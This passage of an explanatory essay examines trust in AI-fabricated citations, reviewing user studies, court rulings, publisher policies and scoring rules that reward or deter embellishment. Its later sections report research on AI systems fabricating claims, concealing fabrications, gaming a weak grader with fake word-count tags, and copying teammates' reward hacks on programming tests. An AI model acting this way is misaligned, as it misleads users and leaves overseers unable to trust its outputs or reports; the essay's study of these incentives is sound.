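The table shows how often students adopted the assistant's answer when it disagreed with theirs. The last column is their rating, from 1 to 7, of how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation.

| Assistant's record | First question | Fourth question | Fifth question | Would follow its advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80% | 95% | 95% | 4.1 |
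| Right half the time | 77% | 54% | 80% | 3.9 |
| Always wrong | 56% | 35% | 61% | 2.5 |

Errors on earlier questions made students rely less on later answers, but many still followed them. On the fourth question, more than half of the students who disagreed with the assistant that was wrong half the time still adopted its answer. Compared with students whose assistant was always right, they rated theirs as wrong more often but were almost as willing to follow its advice in real life.

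Reliance rose again on the fifth question because the researchers had chosen one that each student was unsure about, not because trust had recovered. Average confidence was 21%, compared with 91% for the first four questions. People seem to follow even a discredited adviser when they have little idea of the answer, which is also when they are most likely to ask a chatbot.

Trust fell only when students learned the correct answers. Without that feedback, participants adopted an always-wrong assistant's answers 48% of the time and an always-right assistant's answers 38% of the time. They could not tell from the conversations alone which assistant was unreliable.

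People also lose more trust after a wrong answer than they gain after a correct one. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants judged chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine, then found out whether each was correct. Their trust rose by an average of 0.45 points after a correct answer and fell by 1.42 points after a wrong one. If those changes simply added up, about three correct answers would make up for one wrong one.

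Errors that users don't notice cannot lower their trust. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave people flawed explanations of a model's reasoning and found that their trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's conclusion. People who agreed more also noticed fewer errors. An official who favors later school start times is therefore less likely to question the invented trial than one who opposes them.

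In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of surveyed users said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. Some in the last group had not known about hallucinations until the survey showed them an example. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure", which is close to "false in everything". Others already knew that chatbots invent things, and some of them described a gradual decline in trust.

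### Corrections and stated doubt

A chatbot can limit the damage by correcting itself. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) compared ways of correcting a social chatbot's error and found that only self-correction fixed the error without harming the chatbot's credibility. Correction worked better when users felt a social connection to the chatbot, but only if the chatbot corrected itself. Some users still trusted the chatbot slightly less than before.

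Some of this recovery may be unwarranted. Participants took the correction as a sign that Drew learned from mistakes and would be more reliable in future. A person who admits an error may well be more careful next time, but correcting one answer doesn't usually retrain a language model. Even after the school official points out that the trial doesn't exist and the chatbot apologizes, the same system may still invent another trial for the next person who asks.

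Stated uncertainty may also soften the fall in trust for AI systems, but the evidence is less clear than for witnesses. *When Should I Trust This?* tested four ways of showing confidence, including percentages, labels and wording combined with sources. But the fall of 1.42 points is an average over answers marked as high and low confidence, so it doesn't show whether a warning helped. The witness experiments suggest that a warning would help only if it appeared on the right claims. A disclaimer that any answer may contain errors applies equally to all 20 claims in the school summary, so it gives the official no reason to trust some more than others.

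### Where jurors and AI users differ

Experimenters always show mock jurors the error, whereas the school official has to find it. Mock jurors' reactions may therefore show how people respond to a fabrication once it is discovered, but they are little help in understanding the more common situation in which nobody checks. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that the bigger danger in that situation is too much trust.

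Jurors also apply a stricter standard than the official. They should convict only if they have no reasonable doubt, so a modest loss of credibility can change a verdict. They can't investigate the rest of the testimony themselves, whereas the official can look up the other studies, so lower trust could lead the official to check more instead of rejecting everything.

Jurors usually don't know a witness, but many people use the same chatbot every day. That experience could make users more forgiving of one error, or more confident in the system than its accuracy justifies. In another of Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%, and a good track record helped the AI advisers more than the human ones.

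The evidence that a witness's mistakes tend to be isolated may be the hardest to apply to AI. It depends on how people perceive and remember an event, and a language model that summarizes research has not witnessed anything. The tests on legal questions showed that errors cluster strongly in some systems and hardly at all in others, so a reader who treats every fabrication as an isolated mistake could be as wrong as one who rejects the whole output.

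None of these AI experiments asked readers to judge the remaining claims in a long report after learning that one source was invented. Researchers could test this by adapting Lavis and Brewer's design. They could give everyone the same school summary, tell one group that the trial doesn't exist, tell another that a survey date is wrong, and tell a third nothing. If each group then rated the same unaffected claims, the differences would show how far distrust spreads and whether it spreads further after an invention than after a mistake.

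## How courts, journals and publishers treat AI-written text with a false citation

Judges, editors and website moderators now regularly receive documents that are mostly sound but cite a source that does not exist. Some reject the whole document, and others remove the false part and keep the rest. Those who reject the whole document may believe that the fake source casts doubt on everything else, that a harsh response will deter others, or that checking the remainder would take more time than the document is worth.

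### Two expert witnesses

Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation, was the state's expert in *Kohls v. Ellison*, a lawsuit over a Minnesota law against political deepfakes. He drafted his written testimony with help from GPT-4o and typed "[cite]" where he meant to add references later. Law360's *4 Do's And Don'ts For Trial Lawyers Using Generative AI* (2025) explains that the model filled the gaps with invented sources and Hancock didn't notice. He knew and agreed with the three statements involved, and had meant to cite his own article for one of them.

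Judge Laura Provinzino excluded Hancock's entire declaration in January 2025. According to Government Technology, she did not dispute that he was qualified, but she refused the state's offer of a version without the errors. She wrote that the fake sources had shattered his credibility and that a court should be able to trust what a witness declares under penalty of perjury. She accepted that the state's lawyers had not known about the errors. But in a passage quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attorneys May Have to Ask Expert Witnesses* (2025), she reminded them that they may now have to ask experts whether they used AI and how they checked its output.

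Four months later, a California judge faced a similar problem and removed one paragraph of an expert's testimony. Music publishers were suing Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the two sides disagreed about how many Claude conversations Anthropic should hand over. Anthropic's expert, Olivia Chen, cited an article whose supposed authors had never worked together. In a declaration filed in *Concord v. Anthropic* (2025), a lawyer for Anthropic explained that the link, journal, volume, pages and year were correct, but that the title and authors were wrong because someone had used Claude to format the reference.

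In *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen called the faulty citation "a plain and simple AI hallucination". But she distinguished it from *Kohls* because the article existed and a person had found it through a Google search. She struck the paragraph that relied on the reference and noted that the error undermined the credibility of the whole declaration.

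That loss of credibility may have affected the size of the sample the court ordered. Anthropic wanted a 25% margin of error, and the publishers wanted 5%. With the other values the court used, the standard formula gives samples of about 1 million and 26 million conversations, respectively. The experts agreed that anything from 10% to 25% would be statistically valid. Van Keulen chose about 11.3%, near the strict end of that range, and ordered a sample of 5 million. Correcting the title also did not settle whether the source supported the claim, because the publishers had pointed out in a filing that the real article gave a range of 10% to 50%, not the 25% Anthropic proposed (Concord Music, 2025).

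Both judges relied mainly on belief but reached different conclusions. Both errors arose when someone used a model for a clerical task, and nobody seems to have intended to deceive the court. The difference is that Chen's reference led to a real article that someone had consulted, while Hancock's did not lead to any real article. Provinzino could have checked the new references, so belief did not require her to refuse a corrected version. Her refusal makes more sense as a way to protect the value of sworn statements, like the forfeiture rules for insurance claims.

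### When the lawyer invents the cases

A judge can look up every case a lawyer's brief cites, so the argument doesn't depend on whether the lawyer is trustworthy. Courts therefore sanction lawyers for citing invented cases mostly to deter the practice and because judges and opponents waste time looking for the cases.

In *Fletcher v. Experian*, decided in February 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 over a brief with fabricated quotations. The judges indicated that the penalty would probably have been lighter if she had been more candid about what happened. The fine applied to the lawyer, and her client's appeal still depended on its merits.

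In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, decided the same month, a lawyer had kept filing fake citations despite warnings. Judge Katherine Polk Failla of the federal court in Manhattan went much further and entered a default judgment, so his client lost without a decision on the merits. This is the closest a court has come to veto scoring in these cases, but Failla was punishing repeated misconduct, not a single fabrication. Much of the penalty also fell on the client, who hadn't written the filings.

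### Invented studies behind a government policy

In June 2026, the US health department, HHS, announced new conditions for grants to prevent teen pregnancy. Programs had to teach abstinence and "body literacy", which HHS defined as understanding how a healthy body works. Its grant notices cited seven articles. According to a declaration from the plaintiffs, two appeared to be completely made up, and three more were not in the journals named, although other journals had published articles with similar titles.

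In *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), Judge Christopher Cooper called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He temporarily blocked the new policy in August but did not restore the grants HHS had already ended.

Cooper would very likely have blocked the policy even if every reference had been real. Apart from the fake studies, he found that the conditions were probably too vague to follow, contradicted the evidence and departed from earlier policy without acknowledging the change. The fake studies take up only a few sentences of his 61-page opinion, but some coverage made them sound like the main reason for the ruling. HealthDay's *Community health grants spared for now* (2026) led with them, and Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) argued, reasonably, that they appeared exactly where the law demanded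 evidence.

US law requires an agency to explain its decisions reasonably, and without the fake studies it had cited, HHS had little evidence for requiring body literacy. HHS acknowledged in its own notices a "near absence" of education standards on the subject. The requirement therefore lost its support, but Cooper did not reason that HHS must be wrong about everything. The school official's main conclusion would also lose its support if it rested on the invented trial.

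### Fake references in medical papers

Far more fake references appear in research papers than in court rulings. Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) audited about 2.5 million biomedical papers published since January 2023 for *Fabricated citations*, a letter in The Lancet. For the 97.1 million references with an identifier from PubMed, a database of medical research, they compared the cited title with the record for that identifier. A language model screened out formatting differences. They classified each remaining mismatch as a fabricated reference if a search of four databases found no such work, or as an error if the work existed under a different identifier.

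The researchers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained at least one, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 from January to mid-February 2026. The timing fits the spread of AI writing tools, but the researchers said more activity by paper mills, which sell fraudulent manuscripts, and changes in which journals PubMed covers might also have contributed.

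The true numbers are probably higher, because the Lancet audit skipped the 23% of references without a PubMed identifier and the researchers did not measure how many fabrications their system missed. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) conservatively estimates that four large collections of papers contained 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025. However, when three reviewers checked a sample from the Lancet audit, the system's precision was 91%, so about one flagged reference in 11 may not have been a fabrication.

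The counts also suggest that when a paper has one fake reference, most of its others are still real. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that 2,564 of the affected papers had one or two fabricated references, while 246 had three or more. Across all the papers, about one reference in 24,000 was fabricated. If the affected papers had reference lists of average length, with about 39 checked references each, then setting aside one fabrication per paper leaves roughly 108,000 references, of which 1,236, or about 1.1%, were fabricated. Each other reference in a paper with one known fake is therefore more than 250 times as likely to be fake as a reference in the full set, but about 99% of them are real, much the same share as in İlter's far smaller audit.

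Some papers contain many false citations. In one 2025 paper about urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked did not exist. Each fake reference matched the paper's narrow topic and named real urologists as authors.

### Does a fake reference invalidate the findings?

In January 2026, GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, reported invented references in about 50 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had accepted the year before. The conference's organizers replied that the papers' content was not necessarily invalid, since an author might have given a model a partial description of a real source and asked it to format the reference. Roughly the same thing happened to Anthropic's expert. The researcher Kyunghyun Cho wrote, in a post reproduced by GPTZero, that he and a colleague had checked the references flagged in their paper, publicly explained what had happened and notified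 the conference.

ICLR, another large AI conference, took a harder line for 2026, warning authors that falsehoods generated by a language model could lead to rejection without review. Defenders of this approach usually argue that a fake reference is evidence of how the authors worked. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the computer science section of the preprint server arXiv, made this point to Nature: if authors miss such simple problems, "what else are they not checking for?"

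The strength of that reply depends on what supports a paper's findings. If a paper reports an experiment and shares its data, a fake reference in the introduction barely affects the result. It matters even less for a proof that readers can check themselves. But a review article summarizes other people's work, so its references are its evidence. The argument for leniency is therefore weakest for reviews, including the school official's summary. Topaz and colleagues also found more fabrication in reviews, with 16.7 fake references per 10,000 papers compared with 10.6 for other types.

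Topaz and colleagues recommend that publishers correct or retract a paper when fake references compromise its conclusions. They also want publishers to check references automatically before peer review and screen papers already in print. In a commentary on the study, the editors Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara put more of the responsibility on authors, who they think should answer for the whole manuscript, including its references. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* lists a case in which the editors of a higher education journal themselves coauthored an editorial with fake references.

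### A one-year ban

In May 2026, arXiv publicized a penalty that applies to authors as well as their papers. Researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science use the site to share work before peer review. If a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that nobody checked an AI system's output, its authors cannot post anything for a year. Such evidence includes hallucinated references and leftover chatbot comments, such as an offer to revise a summary. Some authors must then get their next papers accepted by a peer-reviewed journal or conference before posting them. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that this condition typically ends after three papers.

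The people in charge at arXiv have given all three kinds of reason. Dietterich wrote in his announcement, quoted by FlowingData (2026), that such evidence means "we can't trust anything in the paper". He also told Nature that arXiv was publicizing its penalties to deter careless use of AI. Sigurðsson stressed the workload, saying that the growing number of submissions held for review puts "a major strain" on staff and volunteer moderators.

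If the Lancet counts are a guide, Dietterich's "anything" is too strong as a claim about probability, but it is easier to defend as a claim about the work of checking. Suppose a moderator can screen an ordinary submission in 10 minutes but would need three hours to properly check one with a fake reference. The moderator could screen 18 other papers in that time. Rejecting the suspect paper may then be sensible even if it is probably sound, because its authors can check it more easily than a volunteer can.

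Neither argument fully explains why the ban lasts a year. Distrust of one paper justifies rejecting that paper, but the authors might be careful with their next one. A long ban makes more sense as deterrence, and it has drawn objections on that basis. ScienceAlert called it harsh to ban dozens or hundreds of coauthors because one of them included a fake reference, and noted that arXiv has no similar ban for poor evidence or illogical arguments. arXiv does exempt collaborations of thousands, which it trusts to identify and punish the person responsible.

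A practical answer to the second objection is that moderators can establish within minutes that a reference doesn't exist, whereas they could argue for weeks about whether an argument is illogical. This is also why a fake reference can attract a harsher penalty than a worse fault that is harder to prove. But if moderators used a system with the Lancet audit's precision and nobody reviewed its results, they would accuse too many innocent authors, so it is essential that arXiv requires incontrovertible evidence and hears appeals.

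### Wikipedia's deletions and Deloitte's refund

In August 2025, English Wikipedia's editors adopted a rule, called G15, that treats fake references as evidence about a whole page. Editors normally discuss a proposed deletion for about a week, but G15 lets an administrator immediately delete a page that shows clear signs that a language model wrote it and no human reviewed it. These signs include references that do not exist, text addressed to the chatbot's user, and citations that make no sense, such as a link to a paper about beetles in an article about computing.

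The rule is based on the premise that a person who had read the page would have removed the fake reference, so the other claims are probably unchecked too, though not necessarily false. Under the policy, editors should not treat one broken link as conclusive, because people make typing errors and websites disappear. The time needed for checking matters at least as much as doubt about the claims, because a chatbot can produce an article in seconds and a volunteer might need an afternoon to verify it.

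The Australian government paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a computer system that penalizes welfare recipients who miss their obligations. After the report's publication in 2025, Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that did not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosed that it had used GPT-4o, and agreed to repay the final installment of its fee, but kept most of the money. The government department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

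Rudge also found the corrections troubling. He pointed out that the new version sometimes replaced one fake source with several real ones for the same claim, which suggested to him that the original claim had not rested on any particular evidence. The department's response shows that removing a false citation is not enough if the claim stays and someone then looks for new support. A careful editor would start from the evidence and check whether it still leads to the same recommendation.

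### Fabrication after the penalties

There is little sign so far that any of these responses has reduced fabrication overall. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who keeps a public database of court cases involving AI-invented material, has recorded more than 1,000 cases. He was adding about two a week in early 2025 and two or three a day by that fall, long after the first widely publicized fines. Some of the rise must come from lawyers and judges checking more carefully, and from more people using AI. Fines may have made individual lawyers more careful without offsetting that growth.

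HHS repeated the mistake despite earlier embarrassment. HealthDay notes that a year before the grant notices, The Washington Post had found that several studies cited in a children's health report led by the department's secretary did not exist. The evidence on Deloitte is less clear. In November 2025, journalists found fake references in its report for a Canadian province, but that report had come out in May, before the Australian refund.

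It is too early to tell whether arXiv's ban is working. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reported that research integrity experts supported the ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale. Submissions have not fallen. By October, they had doubled in two years, according to Gault (2026), and arXiv had begun limiting how often authors could submit. It still received 42,000 new papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Those figures don't show how many papers contain fake references. A better test would be to repeat Yin's audit on papers posted before and after May 2026 and to compare arXiv with servers that have no such ban.

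Journals have rarely penalized fake references. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remained uncorrected, so about 45 of the 2,810 had been changed. However severe a journal's policy is, authors who leave a fake reference in a published paper have so far had little reason to expect anyone to act on it.

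## Which rule removes the incentive to embellish

Developers have much more control over an AI system than journals have over authors, because they can score thousands of its outputs and train it toward whatever scored well. The aggregation rule they choose therefore affects which claims are worth making.

A hypothetical writer that wants only the highest expected score must decide whether to add one more claim, which has probability *p* of being true. A language model may never make this calculation, but training reinforces behavior that scores well, so the lowest *p* at which adding the claim raises the expected score shows which claims a rule encourages the model to add. For now, we assume that the grader checks every claim and never makes a mistake.

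### When one more claim pays

Under proportional scoring, an output with *S* true claims out of *T* scores *S*/*T*. Adding a claim that is true with probability *p* gives an expected score of (*S* + *p*)/(*T* + 1), which is higher only if *p* is above *S*/*T*, the output's current accuracy. A writer whose claims are 95% accurate lowers the expected score by adding one that is 90% likely to be true, while a writer at 60% raises it by adding one that is 70% likely.

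This standard is strict for an accurate writer, but it does little to discourage a fabricated claim that helps in some other way, such as by impressing the reader, because the writer can recover most of the lost points by padding.

Scoring coverage as well as precision increases the incentive to guess. For an output with *S* true claims out of *T*, F1@K simplifies to 2*S*/(*T* + *K*) until *S* reaches *K*. Adding a claim with probability *p* of being true then raises the expected score if *p* is above *S*/(*T* + *K*), which is half the current score. With *K* set to 20, a writer with 19 true claims can raise its expected score by adding another claim that is only 50% likely to be true.

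Under penalty scoring, a true claim earns one point and a false one loses λ points. A claim with probability *p* of being true adds *p* − λ(1 − *p*) on average, which raises the expected score if *p* is above λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50% for a one-point penalty, 75% for three points and 90% for nine. It stays the same however many claims or how much filler the output contains.

This holds only if the grader adds up the points. If the grader divides the total by the number of claims, which gave the school summary 50%, a new claim again has to beat the current average. For that summary, the threshold would be 95%. But adding up points rewards every true claim, however trivial, so the grader needs to limit the length or ignore irrelevant claims.

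Under a veto, the incentive to add a claim depends on how outputs with no false claims are scored. Let *v*(*n*) be the score of an output with *n* claims, all true, let *Q* be the chance that the writer's first *n* claims are all true, and let *p* be the chance that a new claim is true. If claims are independent, the expected score is *Q* × *v*(*n*) without the new claim and *Q* × *p* × *v*(*n* + 1) with it. *Q* cancels out, so adding the claim raises the expected score if *p* is above *v*(*n*)/*v*(*n* + 1).

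If a veto applies and the value of a clean output grows in proportion to its length, adding a twentieth claim raises the expected score only if that claim is more than 19/20, or 95%, likely to be true. The threshold is 50% for the second claim and 99% for the hundredth. If every clean output gets the same score, adding an uncertain claim always lowers the expected score, and the safest output is a single obvious truth. That kind of veto removes the incentive to embellish because it gives no reward for being informative.

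Even the version that rewards length can leave errors in most outputs. If each claim available to the writer is 95% likely to be true, its expected score peaks at 19 or 20 claims, and more than 60% of outputs that long contain an error. The writer accepts frequent zeros because its error-free outputs score high enough to make up for them.

The table shows how probable a twentieth claim must be for adding it to raise the expected score, given the first 19. The penalty for a false claim is nine points, points are summed rather than averaged, and *K* is 20.

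| Rule | First 19 all true | One of the 19 invented | Five of the 19 invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | Never pays unless certain | 95% | 74% |
| F1@20 | 49% | 46% | 36% |
| Penalty | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Veto, value grows with length | 95% | No minimum | No minimum |
| Veto, same value at any length | Never pays unless certain | No minimum | No minimum |

Only the penalty threshold stays the same as the output gets worse. Once a writer has invented some claims, proportional scoring and F1 penalize further inventions less, and a veto doesn't penalize them at all.

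### Telling the model what an error costs

These thresholds assume that the writer knows the penalty and how likely each claim is to be true. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, which would satisfy the first assumption. Some human exams already include the penalty in their instructions, such as India's engineering entrance exam, which deducts marks for wrong answers.

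One reason to state the penalty for a fabricated claim is that the right penalty varies with the harm the claim could do. An invented meaning for an acronym does little harm, while an invented weight limit for an elevator could be dangerous. If the penalty is hidden, a model that guesses freely will do better when the penalty is low, and a model that abstains often will do better when it is high. Stating the penalty lets the same model do well in both cases by adjusting how often it abstains.

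In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on 4,326 short factual questions with four models that newer ones have since replaced. They also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The table compares ordinary accuracy, with no penalty stated, to the average score per question when the instructions set a one-point penalty for errors.

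| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Score with stated penalty | Score with penalty and safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced wrong answers in every model, but it also reduced accuracy, because some of the answers it withheld were right. A developer that selects models by accuracy would reject it, while one that uses the stated penalty would adopt it.

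The second assumption was a bigger problem. The models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of three and nine points, so they would have done better by declining every question. A penalty creates an incentive to leave out doubtful claims, but the model also has to identify them.

Kalai and colleagues noted in 2025 that their theory could count a longer answer as an error if it contains any falsehood, which amounts to a veto. They added that it would be more natural to consider how many falsehoods the answer contains.

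Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, score long answers claim by claim during training. They give one point for a true claim and none for a false one, then subtract 0.6 points for every claim. A true claim therefore adds 0.4 points and a false one subtracts 0.6, so including a claim raises the expected score only if it is more than 60% likely to be true. If they subtracted a full point per claim, even a claim certain to be true would add nothing, and the best strategy would be to make as few claims as possible. Models trained at that setting became too cautious.

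### How often current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses a one-point penalty for wrong answers in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, its test of factual knowledge in subjects such as law, health and software. Right answers raise the net score, which runs from −100 to 100, and refusals have no effect.

The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model gave a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or a refusal, when it failed to answer correctly. In late 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort had the lowest rate, 4%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% at maximum effort in September, down from 92% for its predecessor (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The questions were later revised, so the comparison with Google's models is approximate.

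A model that knows little can still have a low hallucination rate if it holds back when it doesn't know the answer. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%. A model with a high rate can still be right in most of its answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and didn't fully answer another 9%. Its hallucination rate would then be about 57%, although about 87% of its full answers were right.

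Such a model can lead the ranking because, under a one-point penalty, guessing raises the expected score if the guess is more than 50% likely to be right. With a nine-point penalty, the same answers would score 79 − 108, or −29, which is worse than refusing every question. The model might have refused more often if it had been told about the higher penalty, but Kalai and colleagues' results suggest it might not have refused often enough.

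### Checking five claims out of 20

Graders can rarely check every claim. Suppose a grader picks five of the school summary's 20 claims at random and scores the summary on those five alone. If one claim is fabricated, the grader has a 5/20, or 25%, chance of finding it. With two fabrications, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (15/20 × 14/19), or 45%. With four, it is 72%.

The table shows how many points out of 100 the writer should expect to lose, compared with an output with 20 true claims. Here the nine-point penalty is averaged over the claims the grader checks, and scores can fall below zero.

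| Fabrications | Proportional, 5 or 20 checks | Penalty, 5 or 20 checks | Veto, 5 checks | Veto, 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 50 | 25 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 45 | 100 |
| 4 | 20 | 200 | 72 | 100 |

Under proportional scoring, extra checks make the score more precise but don't increase the expected loss. With five checks, the writer has a 25% chance of losing 20 points, an average loss of five. With 20 checks, it loses five points for certain. Under a veto, each extra check adds five points to the expected loss from a single fabrication, because finding it removes the whole score. That makes a veto attractive to a grader who can make only a few checks.

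Penalty scoring can produce an even larger expected loss from the same five checks, but only if the grader ignores unchecked claims. If the grader instead assumes they are true and gives each a point, a fabrication has a 75% chance of gaining a point and a 25% chance of losing nine. Including a claim then raises the expected score if the claim is more than 60% likely to be true, down from 90%. The grader would have to raise the penalty to 39 points to restore the 90% threshold.

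A veto also deters embellishment less when only some claims are checked. If the first 19 claims are certain and the output's value grows with its length, adding a twentieth raises the expected value if that claim is more than 80% likely to be true, instead of the 95% needed when every claim is checked. Adding an invented claim raises the expected value if it makes a passing output more than a third more valuable, since the output still passes 75% of the time. One extra claim among 20 wouldn't normally add that much, but an invented trial that seems to settle the question might.

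Mistaken rejections make honesty less rewarding. If the grader checks all 20 claims and wrongly rejects 2% of true ones, a completely accurate summary passes a veto only 67% of the time. A fabrication therefore lowers the writer's expected score by 67 points instead of 100.

### The second fabrication

In the last column of the table, marginal deterrence disappears after the first fabrication because the next three add no penalty. The economist George Stigler described this problem in a 1970 analysis of criminal penalties, noting that a thief who would lose a hand for stealing $5 might as well steal $5,000.

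A writer that can still delete its only fabrication has a strong incentive to do so, because that restores the full score. Marginal deterrence matters when deletion is no longer possible or would ruin the output. For example, a research agent may have invented a figure early on and based the rest of its work on it. If the agent knows that the report will fail anyway, a veto gives it no reason not to invent a source for the figure too.

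If the writer only suspects that it has already made a false claim, it still has something to lose by adding another, but less. With a 36% chance that the rest of the output is clean, a new fabrication lowers the expected score by 36 points under a fully checked veto, compared with 100 if the rest were certain to be clean.

Random checks restore some deterrence against each additional fabrication, because each one makes the grader more likely to find at least one. With five checks, the first four fabrications add about 25, 20, 15 and 12 points to the expected loss, while under penalty scoring each adds 50.

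The penalty has this advantage only if scores can fall below zero. Suppose the grader checks all 20 claims, awards one point for each true claim, deducts nine for each false one and treats any negative total as zero. An output with two fabrications gains 18 points and loses 18, so its score is already zero and a third fabrication can't lower it. A severe penalty with a floor at zero therefore works much like a veto.

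### What it costs to admit a fabrication

Suppose the writer realizes after submitting the school summary that it invented the trial. If the grader will check five claims under a veto, staying silent earns an expected 75 points, while admitting the fabrication earns zero. The veto is meant to discourage fabrication, but here it gives the writer a strong reason to hide it.

Proportional and penalty scoring avoid this problem if the grader scores only the claims checked. Admitting a fabrication lowers the score by five points under proportional scoring and by 50 under the nine-point penalty, the same loss the writer should expect from staying silent. Even a small bonus for admitting it would then make honesty the better choice.

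A grader could soften the veto by letting a writer that admits a fabrication keep part of the score. With one fabrication and five checks, a writer that stays silent scores 75 points on average, so admission is the better choice only if it leaves the writer with more than 75. But then a writer could invent a study, confess immediately and lose less than 25 points, so leniency toward confession weakens the deterrent against fabrication. Courts face a similar tension when someone withdraws false testimony. More checking reduces the leniency needed, because with 10 checks silence scores only 50 points on average, and admission only has to leave the writer with more than that.

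OpenAI has tried to avoid the trade-off by scoring the admission separately from the answer. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer, so a model that admits to cheating keeps any reward it gained by cheating and earns more for the admission.

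A model could also try to fool the confession's grader, but *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that honesty is usually easier. On a programming task, a model might have a 10% chance of succeeding honestly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so cheating is more likely to be rewarded. Even if the model could also trick the confession's grader 50% of the time, it would do better to confess whenever that grader is more than 50% likely to accept an honest account. That should be common, since a model that cheated on purpose can point to exactly what it did.

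An experiment with a weak grader supports this argument. The model had to write sentences with specified numbers of words, and the grader counted badly. The model learned to put "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words, and the grader became worse at spotting failures. The same grader scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

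Across tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. The share of violations that went unreported depends on how often the model broke instructions, which this figure doesn't show. If it broke them in 20% of cases, for example, it would have hidden or missed about a fifth of its violations.

Most missed confessions came from real confusion, such as the model not noticing a mistake. Confessions may therefore work better for deliberate embellishment than for habitual gap-filling, where the model may not recognize that it invented anything. A model might also answer honestly about the instructions it lists while overlooking a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

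OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behavior without preventing it. The main answer keeps its reward even when the model confesses, so the confession adds no deterrent. A confession could still help the school official by showing which study to check first. But if developers lowered the main answer's reward because of a confession, the model would again have an incentive not to confess.

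### When one agent's cheating spreads

A scoring rule may also influence systems that see only others' results. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. They could submit correct code or report the faulty test, but the instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test.

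Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a separate test, copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents also saw a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate.

Rejecting the cheat before other agents saw it also gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record (34%) cheated too. One possible reason is that a cheat in the record, even with a score of zero, still showed agents how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop them from spreading.

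Warnings worked best if they came early. When agents couldn't tell from the record whether a cheat had been accepted, a warning from an honest teammate cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. Once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

By analogy, if one agent's fabricated study passes a check and stays in a team's shared notes, other agents may treat fabrication as acceptable. A developer that applies a veto should therefore give the failed report a zero and also remove it from those notes.

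But the analogy has limits. The agents were copying a programming trick, not inventing facts, and no honest answer could pass their test, whereas a summary without the invented trial could still score well. The agents were also responding to text they had read, while a training score changes the model itself. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and mainly used one model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

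### If embellishment is a habit

To curb habitual embellishment, a rule has to change which outputs training reinforces. Developers often have a model answer the same request several times and then reinforce the answers that score above the group's average. If every answer gets the same score, the model learns nothing from the comparison.

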